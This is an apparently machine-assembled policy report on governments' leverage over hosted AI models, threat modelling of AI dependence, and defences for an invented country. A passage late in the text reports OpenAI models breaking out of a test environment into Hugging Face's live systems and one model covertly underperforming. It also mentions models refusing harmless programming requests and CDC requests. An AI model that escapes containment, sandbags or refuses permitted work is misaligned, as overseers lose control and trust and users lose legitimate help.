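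## When does a supplier's dominance become leverage?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it asked Britain and France for nothing in return for restoring their access. In another dispute, it could demand a concession. The threat would work only if the foreign country expected to lose more by refusing than by conceding, and a supplier can dominate a market without being able to do that much harm.

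### Watching the network and shutting others out

Farrell and Newman (2019) give the standard account of this kind of power in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers join where most others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

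"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses SWIFT as one of its two main examples. SWIFT is a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of EU sanctions that the United States had pushed for.

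Farrell and Newman set two conditions. The state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it use that authority. In their other example, the internet, the United States met both conditions for surveillance. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game". But Washington had no agency that could make American internet companies cut off foreigners, as it could with banks.

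| | SWIFT | American internet companies in 2019 | Hosted AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do most users rely on a few hubs? | Yes, on one | Yes | Yes, mostly on American providers |
| Who has authority over them? | The EU and the United States | The United States | The United States, and China for its own providers |
| Can that state watch? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by targeting chosen foreigners |
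| Can it shut others out? | Yes, if both agree | No | Yes, through export law, though the legal basis is disputed |

A bank that left SWIFT on its own would have few banks to exchange messages with, but a hospital can change AI models without any other hospital following it. This makes any single AI provider a weak hub. Cost concentrates the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on how economies of scale in computing power, data and talent favour a few large developers. Few countries can afford to produce a rival, so the American providers together act as a hub that only the US government can close.

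Farrell and Newman note that oil is hard to use as a weapon in this way, because the market has many sellers and no single point of control. Because Chinese models offer an alternative, control over AI is less concentrated than control over SWIFT but more concentrated than control over oil.

### What a country would pay to keep its models

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) models this idea as a bargaining problem in which a threatened country complies only if complying leaves it better off than refusing. One of its examples is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States threatened to stop supporting the pound during a run on the currency, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. Britain was an American ally, but it couldn't replace that support in time.

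A simple version for AI uses four quantities. H is the harm that losing the models would do each day, S is the number of days needed to switch to a substitute, and f is the share of the harm that a fallback, such as staff doing the work by hand, would prevent. The country's loss is then L = H × S × (1 − f). Finally, p is the country's estimate of the chance that the supplier would carry out its threat. The country should give in if conceding would harm it less than p × L.

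Suppose a European country plans a tax on foreign technology companies that would raise €300 million. The US government threatens to cut off American AI models unless the country drops the tax. Losing the models would cause €20 million of harm a day, a fallback would prevent 40% of that harm, and the country thinks there is a 25% chance that the US would carry out the threat. These numbers are invented.

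| | 10-day replacement | 200-day replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no fallback | €200 million | €4 billion |
| Prevented by the fallback | €80 million | €1.6 billion |
| The country's loss, L | €120 million | €2.4 billion |
| Loss to the American side | €400 million | €400 million |
| The country's expected loss, p × L | €30 million | €600 million |
| Does it drop the €300 million tax? | No | Yes |

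The supplier's market share is the same in both columns. The country gives in only because replacing the models would take 200 days, and the break-even point is 100 days. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the same point about the chips and equipment behind AI, where a chokepoint's power depends on market share but also on switching costs, stocks, and the time needed to test a replacement and build new capacity.

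The American side's loss affects p. If the country refuses and Washington carries out the threat, the providers lose €400 million in sales and the tax remains. Washington might do it anyway, to make other countries believe its next threat. But a country that could replace the models in ten days would lose less than the American side, and would have good reason to think Washington was bluffing.

The model assumes that a country decides like one person comparing sums of money, which governments don't do. Frieden (2026) argues in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* that pressure has to change the domestic politics of the country it targets. If the army is blocking a concession, a cut-off that mostly hurts banks may achieve little. The daily harm would not be constant either. It might fall as staff got used to working without the AI models, or rise as unread scans piled up.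 And a country that gives in once may face another demand next year, so p × L understates what it would gain by becoming harder to threaten.

### Providers, home states and large customers

A provider can press its own customers over prices, terms and limits on use. If testing a replacement model would cost a hospital €60,000, its provider could raise the price by almost €5,000 a month before switching paid for itself within a year. Business customers have had some success pushing back. Anthropic loosened its 30-day retention rule after banks and healthcare companies struggled to accept it, and Ramp judged in October that buyers had the advantage in contract talks. But *Digital Disintegration*, a 2025 article in the journal International Organization, argues that a handful of firms, which it calls "digital warlords", now set the terms on which anyone may use advanced AI. A small customer,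 or one that needs the most capable model, has much less room to bargain than Ramp's average software buyer.

Pressure from a provider's home government is harder to resist than pressure from a single provider, because the government can apply it through all of its country's providers at once. The government also loses less. A provider that cuts off a country loses its own sales there, whereas a government that orders the cut-off gets the concession while the companies bear most of the cost.

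A home state can also offer access as a reward. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a five-gigawatt AI campus. Clayton and colleagues find that threats push countries to produce more at home, while rewards do so more weakly. An offer of better models may therefore create longer-lasting dependence than a threat to withdraw them.

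Governments that are large customers can also pressure providers, as the Pentagon did when it threatened to blacklist Anthropic over its limits on Claude. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, sees a pattern in which the US government increases the pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. If a provider gives in and changes how it trains its models, the change reaches every customer, including foreigners who are not part of the dispute.

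Most foreign governments can't do the same. A threat not to buy works when the seller would struggle to find other buyers, and a single European health ministry is a small part of an American provider's business. Together, though, foreign customers make up a large part of it. Anthropic has said that 80% of its consumer use is overseas, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*.

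### Satellite internet in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and both the company and the US government have reportedly exploited that reliance or threatened to. In September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Reuters cited three people familiar with the order, and SpaceX disputed the report. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink for aiming struggled, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Musk is not reported to have asked Ukraine for anything, so this was a withdrawal of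 access and not leverage, though it would have made any later threat easier to believe.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy turned down the first US proposal for access to Ukraine's minerals. In February 2025, American negotiators then raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, according to three sources in Global News' *U.S. threatened to cut Ukraine’s Starlink access over minerals*. Musk denied it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal*.

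Ukraine's position resembled the case in the 200-day column. The daily harm from losing Starlink would have included soldiers' deaths, and the army had tens of thousands of Starlink terminals, which do not work with other companies' satellites. The French company Eutelsat was soon in talks with the EU about filling the gap. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that Eutelsat had about 600 satellites in low orbit to Starlink's 7,000, but said it matched Starlink's coverage and speed of response in Europe. Even if that was right, switching would still have required buying new terminals, shipping them to the front and training soldiers to use them.

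Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, on better terms than those it had first rejected. The agreement fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Washington had also paused arms deliveries and intelligence sharing in March. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant state's power to this ability to combine threats across separate relationships. A country that bargains over AI models with the United States may also be bargaining over tariffs and air defence.

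### GPS and the European alternative

The possibility of a GPS cut-off was enough to make Europe build its own satellite navigation system. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, so a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. EU governments approved Galileo, the European system, in 2002, and it opened to users in December 2016. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the signal in this way, but Europe kept building Galileo.

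In the model's terms, Europe faced a large daily harm from losing GPS and a substitution time of nearly 15 years. The threat was barely credible, since Americans also depend on GPS, and the US government is not known to have used GPS to demand anything from the EU. Europe still spent billions of euros to remove the possibility. An ordinary phone can now use both GPS and Galileo, so the substitution time for most people is close to zero.

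Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible, even between allies, and expect the same duplication in AI. But it would be harder to finish, because a leading AI model from two years ago is far behind, while a navigation satellite from 2016 still does its job. They estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, a country that spent €1 billion to catch up this year would need €8 billion to do it again three years later.

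### Why threats lose their force

Coercion drives customers away, as Farrell and Newman warned the United States in 2019. Countries stay in a network only while it does them more good than harm. Losing allies would hurt Washington most, because they are best able to build alternatives. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* applies this argument to AI. American leverage will last only while American models are clearly better and the terms are reliable enough for allies to stay.

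A country may not have to leave its supplier completely. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) find that a dominant state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so a small cut in its market share can make other countries much more secure. In the example above, suppose a tenth of the country's AI use, mostly in hospitals and payments, accounts for two-thirds of the remaining harm. If the country could run models for that tenth itself, its daily loss would fall from €12 million to €4 million. Over 200 days, its expected loss would be €200 million, and it could keep its tax.

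Providers also need foreign revenue, and they can lobby their government. Frieden argues that a threat is credible only if the government making it can withstand pressure from people at home who would bear the cost. In June, a trade association representing Amazon, Apple and Google publicly opposed the order against Anthropic (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). Washington lifted the controls within three weeks. But it had imposed them despite the cost to American companies, and it obtained new safeguards before lifting them.

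Finer controls would weaken this protection. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and model weights, with 18 close allies in the top tier. The Trump administration cancelled it that May. If providers could apply such tiers to users, Washington could threaten one country without cutting off the others, and the United States would lose much less.

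Rivals can also fill the gap. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. *Inteligencia artificial*, an essay in the Spanish newspaper infoLibre, limits this argument to Fable 5, a commercial product with substitutes. On 2 June, Anthropic had granted 15 governments, including Spain's, access to Mythos, the more restricted model, and they lost that access in less than two weeks. Governments that wanted to use Mythos's hacking skills to defend their networks had no obvious replacement.

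Dependent states have chokepoints of their own. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Farrell now argues, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, that the United States is no longer the only power able to coerce others, and points to China's hold on rare earths. A credible threat to delay chipmaking machines would add to the €400 million in the table. But the Netherlands would give up the sales and have to withstand other pressure that Washington could apply.

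### Did European customers leave after June?

European firms mostly seem to have stayed with their AI suppliers and added others. Researchers and executives interviewed in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* agreed that most European businesses still put performance and value for money ahead of independence. The software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Concern was greater in finance and energy, where regulators worry about reliance on a few suppliers from one country, and among firms with valuable trade secrets.

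Several large companies already mixed models from different countries. Siemens said it used China's DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models, and Renault named Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek among its suppliers. This mix shortens the time needed to replace a supplier, even if most of the work still goes to American models. The time saved depends on whether the second model could take over the first one's tasks, which the companies' statements don't show.

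Public money has mostly stayed with American companies too. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that the UK government spends 90% of its cloud budget with the big American providers, and blamed the high fees customers pay to move data out of those providers' systems. Civo competes with them, so both claims deserve some caution. In a Civo survey, 72% of British IT leaders agreed that innovation in the UK requires domestic infrastructure, but agreeing didn't commit them to paying to move their systems.

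Nearly all of this evidence dates from June, when the models were offline, and nobody appears to have published a count of European firms that switched afterwards. A firm could reasonably have stayed, since Fable 5 was only days old when it went offline and other American models kept working. By the logic of the bargaining model, most firms had a low S and saw little reason to pay to lower it. Their governments have more reason to prepare, because all the firms would need a replacement at once if Washington restricted every American model.

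### Chinese models as a hedge

Chinese open-weight models are the most readily available replacement in that case. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But these models still trail the best American ones on some tasks. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. That gap would matter to a team that uses AI to test a bank's defences, but probably not to a doctor writing discharge letters.

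Beijing could try to use this reliance by withholding the next version, but the pressure would build slowly. Suppose keeping the old model caused no extra harm on the day of the refusal, and the daily harm then rose by €10,000 each day as the model aged. After 200 days the total would be about €200 million, compared with €2.4 billion for the sudden cut-off above. The country would have most of a year to find another supplier before the threat gave Beijing much leverage.

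However, anyone who uses a Chinese model on its developer's own servers can lose access overnight, and the developer can read what they send. Users of other hosts still depend on those hosts' governments. In a survey of start-ups backed by the American investor Y Combinator, nearly half ran most of their live products on open-weight models, predominantly through American hosting companies or on their own hardware. In July the US government was reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it imposed them, a European firm that rented Kimi from an American host as protection against US government action could lose that backup. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough computing power to run them, which for Kimi K3 means at least 64 specialised chips.

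## Where do the threat categories overlap, and how can one model hold them all?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic withdrew access to a model, and when customers got it back, Anthropic had added a filter that also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The US Commerce Department had the power only to stop the model, but using that power led Anthropic to change it. Interception, sabotage, withdrawal and leverage often overlap in this way, because someone who has access for one purpose can often use it for another.

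### What each kind of access allows

| Access | Can its holder read requests? | Change answers? | Stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen copy of stored conversations | Yes | No | No |
| A legal demand for a customer's text | Yes | No | No |
| An export order | No | Not directly | Yes |
| Permission to edit a provider's hidden instructions | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator access at the cloud company | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |
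| Control of a company that decrypts and forwards web traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who connects through it |

Anyone who can change a model can also stop it, for example by setting its filters to refuse everything. A thief who has only a copy of past conversations can't change the model's answers, but one who got that copy with an administrator's login may be able to alter the service as well. Outsiders often can't tell whether an intruder plans to spy or disrupt. American agencies inferred that the Volt Typhoon hackers meant to disrupt utilities partly because the utilities held little that a spy would want.

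The last row describes companies such as Cloudflare. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), explains that encrypted connections to its customers' sites end at Cloudflare's servers, which inspect each request and pass it on. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare took ChatGPT and Claude offline together. An intruder on those servers could read or alter the traffic of both rival providers at once.

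Leverage requires only the power to stop or change the model and a threat that the other side believes. Interception can increase that leverage. Whether a threat works depends on which services the other country most fears losing and how long its officials think a replacement would take, and a government may learn both by reading that country's prompts.

Dependence makes all four threats worse, because a country that discovers a problem has to live with it until it has a replacement. The Pentagon, for example, kept using Claude for months after formally judging Anthropic a danger. Suppose a hospital learns that someone is copying its notes but can't safely switch the model off. It will expose 10 more days of notes if its substitution time is 10 days, and 200 more if it is 200. The same delay prolongs the use of a model that someone may have tampered with.

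### Counted twice, or not at all

When threat categories overlap, it is easy to count one cause several times. Suppose an attacker wants to read a hospital's notes and also alter its model's answers. A stolen administrator login costs €60,000 and makes both possible. Reading the notes then costs another €10,000, and altering the answers another €50,000. The attacker could instead buy the notes from a dishonest employee for €65,000.

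An attacker who pays for the login once can use it for both the notes and the answers, at a total cost of €120,000. An analyst who prices each branch of the attack tree separately would instead choose the employee for the notes, at €65,000 rather than €70,000 through the login, and the login for the answers, at €110,000, for a total of €175,000. The analyst would overestimate the cost of the attack and have the hospital watch its employees when it should protect the login.

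*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) attributes this error to the method, in which the calculation at each branch uses only what lies below it and so misses any step shared with a neighbouring branch. Analysts can avoid the error by keeping track of the steps already chosen or by comparing whole attacks.

Comparing whole attacks gets slow as attack trees grow. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) proves that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share steps, so no known method stays fast on large trees. A laptop can instantly check the 4,096 possible combinations in a tree with 12 steps, but a tree with 60 steps has more than a billion billion. This is a practical reason to keep a national model small.

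Listing one threat under several categories can also distort probabilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the login and uses it to read, alter and stop the service. An analyst who enters that 5% under interception, sabotage and outages, as if the three were unrelated, would put the chance of at least one incident at about 14% instead of 5%. The expected harm is still correct if each entry counts a different harm. A theft that causes a €10 million leak and a €4 million outage costs €14 million whether the analyst lists it once or twice.

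Threat lists omit other causes. When Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, nobody had withdrawn the model, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. The refusals would not fit a list limited to interception, sabotage and withdrawal.

A provider's financial collapse is another cause that analysts can miss, because it involves neither an attacker nor a government. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most leading AI developers carry more debt relative to income than most other industries would tolerate, and they list both market forces and government orders as reasons supply may be unstable. A provider's bankruptcy would leave its customers with much the same problem as a government ban.

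### Capability and intent

Analysts also confuse a supplier's capabilities with its intentions. In the memo that justified blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "potentially manageable" to "unacceptable" during the contract talks. He cited the company's contract terms and its conduct during the dispute.

These reasons concern the company's attitude, and none of them gave Anthropic a new way to reach Claude on classified systems. The California court also noted that the Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, while the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in force.

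The government argued that a supplier's attitude matters when nobody can fully inspect its product. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it said Anthropic might disable or alter Claude if the company felt that the military was crossing its red lines. On that view, the dispute had shown commanders when their supplier might act against them, and they could not wait to see whether it would. The appeals court in Washington gave this argument some weight in April, when it refused to suspend the blacklisting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war.

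A threat model can hold both arguments if it records capability and intent separately. Capability determines whether a threat belongs in the model, and intent affects only how likely it is. Anthropic had no access to the copies already on classified systems, so that threat is excluded however hostile the company was. It could affect future versions through training, so that threat stays in even if the company was friendly. A supplier in a bitter dispute is somewhat more likely to use the access it has, so the government was entitled to raise its estimate of that threat's likelihood.

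People make the same mistake about the models themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where many organisations download open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Much of the press reported that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models followed their instructions, and that calling them rogue shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the environment.

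Their objection fits this incident, in which better containment would have prevented the harm. But it doesn't justify removing models from the list of possible actors, because OpenAI later found one of its models covertly doing worse work than its instructions called for. The incident also shows that a fallback a hospital downloads from Hugging Face could be exposed to a mistake by the provider it was meant to replace.

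### One outage, several explanations

Cloudflare staff initially thought that their November 2025 outage was an attack, and Prince gives two reasons. First, a database query produced a new configuration file every five minutes, and because engineers had updated only part of the database, some files were good and others faulty. The whole network therefore kept recovering and failing, which is unusual for an internal error. Second, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on another company's systems. That was a coincidence, but it looked as if someone was attacking both.

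Cloudflare's failures began at about 11:20, and its engineers did not concentrate on replacing the faulty file until 13:37. If Cloudflare's own engineers could not tell an accident from an attack for two hours, a hospital whose AI tool showed only an error message could not have done so either. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that the website of New Jersey's public transport system had problems on the same day. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry in Britain's register of national risks, states that misconfiguration, accidents and software failures could disrupt telephone networks much as an attack would.

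In the first hour the cause matters little, because staff have to fall back on whatever they use without the model. By the second day it matters a great deal, because an accident will probably be over, while a government order may last for weeks, as it did in June. The hospital can resume using the model when it returns after an accident, but after an attack someone first has to check that the intruder left nothing behind.

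A threat model should therefore record the outcome separately from its cause. A hospital can plan for a three-week loss of its model without deciding whether a cyberattack, legal action or a bankruptcy would cause it.

### Four ways to divide the field

Threat models usually sort their entries by outcome, actor or route. Britain's NCSC started from outcomes, while the EU's 5G assessment put more weight on attackers. The American procurement law that the California court applied to Anthropic combines several of these approaches. It covers an adversary (the actor) that subverts a system (the act) to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it (the outcome). Congress put spying and disruption into one definition, but that definition leaves out harms that no adversary intended.

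Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, start from the ordinary business of suppliers. They list five ways in which a company can shape what an army is able to do:

- Policy: the supplier builds refusals and limits into the model or its terms of use.
- Version changes: an update alters what the model recommends, which errors it makes or which requests it accepts.
- Withdrawal: the supplier suspends, narrows, delays or reprices access, or the customer knows that it might.
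- Limited audit: only the supplier can see why the model refused a request or changed an answer.
- Gradual adaptation: officers and buyers come to expect what the main supplier's model happens to do well, and stop asking for the rest.

None of these requires bad intentions. Wei and Shu write about decision sovereignty, their term for a state's control over such things as which model version runs, when it refuses and who approves the final action. A state whose officers personally approve every strike may still lack it if a supplier's model determined which options they saw.

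Their argument is conceptual and untested, and they use it to promote their own design, whose inner workings they keep as a trade secret. The list is still useful because it covers the CDC's refusals (policy) and the bugs that made Claude Code worse in 2026 (version changes), neither of which fits easily under sabotage. Gradual adaptation is the most original item, since it involves no attack or order. A hospital that stops training staff to work without the model lengthens its own substitution time, which makes every other threat more serious.

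| Division | Typical entry | Good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| By outcome | "Hospitals lose their models" | Estimating harm and planning fallbacks | One cause behind several outcomes |
| By actor | "The home state" | Judging motives and deterrence | Accidents, and several actors using the same route |
| By route | "The update channel" | Finding a weakness that several threats share | How much harm results, and who would want to cause it |
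| By supplier pathway | "Gradual adaptation" | Noticing harm from ordinary business decisions | Outside thieves, shared infrastructure and the reading of customers' text |

Wei and Shu's list omits interception, which is a serious gap. A supplier that read every order a general typed would not fall under any of the five headings, though limited audit would make this harder to detect. Wei and Shu also assume the supplier is in control, so their list has no separate entry for a home state that coerces a supplier.

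No single way of categorizing threats is enough, but a model can combine several if each serves a different purpose. The model can be a table with one row per route, so that a shared route appears only once. Each row lists the actors who could use the route, which helps analysts estimate how likely that is, and the outcomes the route leads to, which determine the harm. Analysts can then check the table against the supplier pathways to find routes they have missed.

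### A model for a country of ten million

Lorvia is an invented country with ten million people and 60 hospitals. Forty hospitals use a model from a provider called Alder to sort emergency calls and write up notes, and the other 20 use one from Birch. The company that runs the electricity grid uses Birch to forecast demand and plan repairs, but its engineers operate the equipment themselves. Alder and Birch have the same home state and rent servers from the same cloud company.

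| Asset | Who could harm it | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound medical decisions | Alder's staff by mistake; an insider or hacker on purpose | Alder's update channel | Wrong answers for weeks |
| Emergency care and grid planning | The home state | An export order that covers both providers | Withdrawal of access |
| Emergency care and grid planning | Nobody on purpose | A fault at the shared cloud company | A short outage |
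| Patients' notes, then emergency care and grid planning | A hostile state's hackers | Administrator access at the shared cloud company | Interception, then an outage |
| The government's freedom to decide | The home state | A threat to issue the export order | Leverage |

To stay small, the model leaves out some real threats, including legal demands for patients' notes and faulty updates from Birch.

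The top of the attack tree is serious damage to Lorvia through its AI providers. Any one of four events would cause it: patients' notes leak, hospitals act on wrong answers, the models stop working, or the government gives in to a threat.

Each event has its own branches. Wrong answers come from Alder's update channel. The models stop if the home state issues an order, if the cloud company has a fault, or if an intruder at the cloud company shuts the machines down. The notes leak if the same intruder copies them. The government gives in only if there is a dispute, the home state could order a withdrawal, and Lorvia expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding.

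The intruder's access leads to both a leak and an outage, and the home state's power over exports leads to both a withdrawal and a concession. A careful drawing shows each of these causes as a single box with lines leading up to its two outcomes.

The scores rest on fictional assumptions. After staff have done what they can by hand, a day without Alder costs Lorvia's hospitals €4 million. A day without Birch costs the hospitals €2 million and the grid €1 million, so losing both costs €7 million a day. Replacing both would take 30 days, and an export order would last longer than that.

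In any year, there is a 5% chance that the home state threatens to cut Lorvia off unless it drops a tax worth €100 million. If Lorvia refuses, there is a 25% chance that the home state carries out the threat. A cutoff would last 30 days and cost Lorvia €7 million a day, or €210 million in total, so its expected loss from refusing is about €53 million. That is less than the €100 million it would lose by dropping the tax, so it refuses.

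The chance of a withdrawal is 2% a year. Threats that the home state carries out contribute 1.25% (a quarter of 5%), and other causes, such as a safety scare like the one in June 2026, contribute 0.75%.

| Branch | Chance in a year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or tampered Alder update | 10% | €1 million a day for 60 days before anyone notices | €6.0 million |
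| Home state withdraws both models | 2% | €7 million a day for 30 days | €4.2 million |
| Fault at the cloud company | 50% | €7 million for one day | €3.5 million |
| Intruder at the cloud company | 1% | €300 million for the leak, plus five days' outage | €3.4 million |
| Lorvia gives in to a threat | 0%, because it would refuse | €100 million | Nothing |

The third and fourth rows both involve the cloud company, and together they come to €6.9 million, more than any other route. Listing them separately makes the faulty update look like the biggest danger. A ministry with one team for outages and another for espionage could easily miss the combined total, since each team would see only one of the two rows.

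In the home state's row, the opposite error would be to count the same sum twice. An analyst who scored threats separately and entered the 1.25% chance that the home state carries one out would add €2.6 million for leverage, which the withdrawal row already includes. That would raise the home state's total from €4.2 million to €6.8 million and move it from third place to almost level with the cloud company.

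### If replacement took 120 days

Suppose instead that replacing both models would take 120 days, perhaps because each hospital has to show that the new model is safe for patients, and that nothing else changes. An export order would still last longer than the replacement takes, so losing both models would cost €840 million. Lorvia's expected loss from refusing would rise to €210 million, so it would give up its €100 million tax. It would give in whenever replacement took more than about 57 days.

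The home state's threats now succeed, so it no longer has to carry them out. This leaves only the 0.75% chance of a withdrawal for other reasons.

| Route | Expected harm with 30-day replacement | Expected harm with 120-day replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Home state's power over exports | €4.2 million, all from withdrawals | €11.3 million: €6.3 million from withdrawals, €5.0 million from concessions |
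| Shared cloud company | €6.9 million | €6.9 million |
| Alder's update channel | €6.0 million | €6.0 million |

The home state moves from last place to first. If the analyst had left its two effects in separate rows, withdrawals would rank only slightly above the faulty update (€6.3 million against €6.0 million), and the change would look minor.

The longer replacement time also lowers the yearly chance of a withdrawal from 2% to 0.75%. Someone who judged Lorvia's safety by counting shutdowns would conclude that it had improved, even though the country had begun to give in to pressure before any shutdown happened. An absence of shutdowns is therefore poor evidence that a country is free from pressure.

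### How far to trust the scores

The ranking of the routes depends on guesses. If the leak cost €100 million instead of €300 million, the cloud company's total would drop to €4.9 million and Alder's update channel would come first. The assumption that an export order would last longer than replacement takes matters even more. The June 2026 order kept users from the model for 19 days. An order of that length would cost Lorvia €133 million whether replacement took 30 days or 120. Lorvia would refuse to give in to the threat either way, and the home state would stay last, at €2.7 million a year.

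Experts' estimates of rare events can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Suppose each route's true figure has a 90% chance of lying between a third of its score and three times its score, and that the errors are independent. The cloud company scores about 60% higher than the home state in the 30-day case, but the probability that it is the bigger danger would be only about 70%. The home state's lead over the cloud company in the 120-day case is no more certain.

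History is little help in estimating the probability of such an order. Washington has issued one in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate anywhere between one in 160 years and more than one a year. That order also covered only one company, and Lorvia's worst case requires an order that covers two.

The scores are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Lorvia's exposure to its home state's export power depends mostly on how long replacement takes and how long an order lasts, and hardly at all on which provider has more customers. Its exposure through the cloud company depends on how damaging a leak of patients' notes would be.

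Lorvia could also be wrong about which models it uses. According to the National Law Review, American defence contractors had this problem after the ban on Claude, and had to work out whether the ban covered an accounting tool powered by Claude, or other companies' software with Claude inside. If the booking system in Birch's 20 hospitals runs on Alder, a faulty Alder update would expose those hospitals too, and €6.0 million is too low. Lorvia can find out which models it uses by asking its software suppliers, and it can measure its substitution time by trying a replacement in one hospital. It has no similar way to measure the chance that a foreign government will issue an order.

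## Which defences work against which threats?

In the Lorvia example, the home state's power over exports caused €11.3 million of expected harm a year when the hospitals needed 120 days to replace their models, but only €4.2 million when they needed 30. The threat from the home state was the same in both cases. Most defences against dependence likewise reduce the harm a threat could do without removing the threat, and some make a different threat worse.

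Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of defence. An organisation should use at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably based in different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model that it can run locally. It should regularly practise moving security-critical work to that model. Governments should include loss of AI access in national risk registers and procurement terms, negotiate guarantees with producing countries, fund enough domestic computing power for their most sensitive services, and keep spending on basic cyber security. A repeat of the June 2026 shutdown would then degrade services without stopping them. This is plausible, but nobody has tested the whole strategy, and the layers differ greatly in cost and in the threats they stop.

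### A second provider

Buying from two providers protects best against ordinary outages. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported the Bank's view that recent failures at Microsoft and at Google's cloud business showed why financial firms should not rely on one supplier of critical software. Form3, a British payments company, runs its systems on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. For AI models, Shelby advises firms to put a layer of software between their applications and the model, and to avoid features that only one provider offers, so that they can change models without rewriting everything.

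A second provider can increase the risk of interception. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking into each provider. A hospital that sends every note to two providers has a nearly 2% chance that thieves get them all. If it sends half its notes to each, the chance of a theft is still nearly 2%, but each theft exposes only half of them. A standby provider that receives nothing until the first one fails adds no risk until then.

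A customer with two American providers could also lose both through a single US government order. Following the advice to use suppliers from different countries often means choosing a Chinese company as the second. A ministry that sent half its requests to DeepSeek's servers would be safer from a cut-off by Washington but more exposed to interception by Beijing. It could avoid that added risk of interception by running a Chinese model's published weights on its own machines.

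### An open-weight model on local machines

Running a model on its own machines protects a hospital from the provider's updates and keeps its notes from the provider's home government. The model may still have flaws from training, and the hospital has to rely on its own security staff, who may be less skilled than a large cloud company's.

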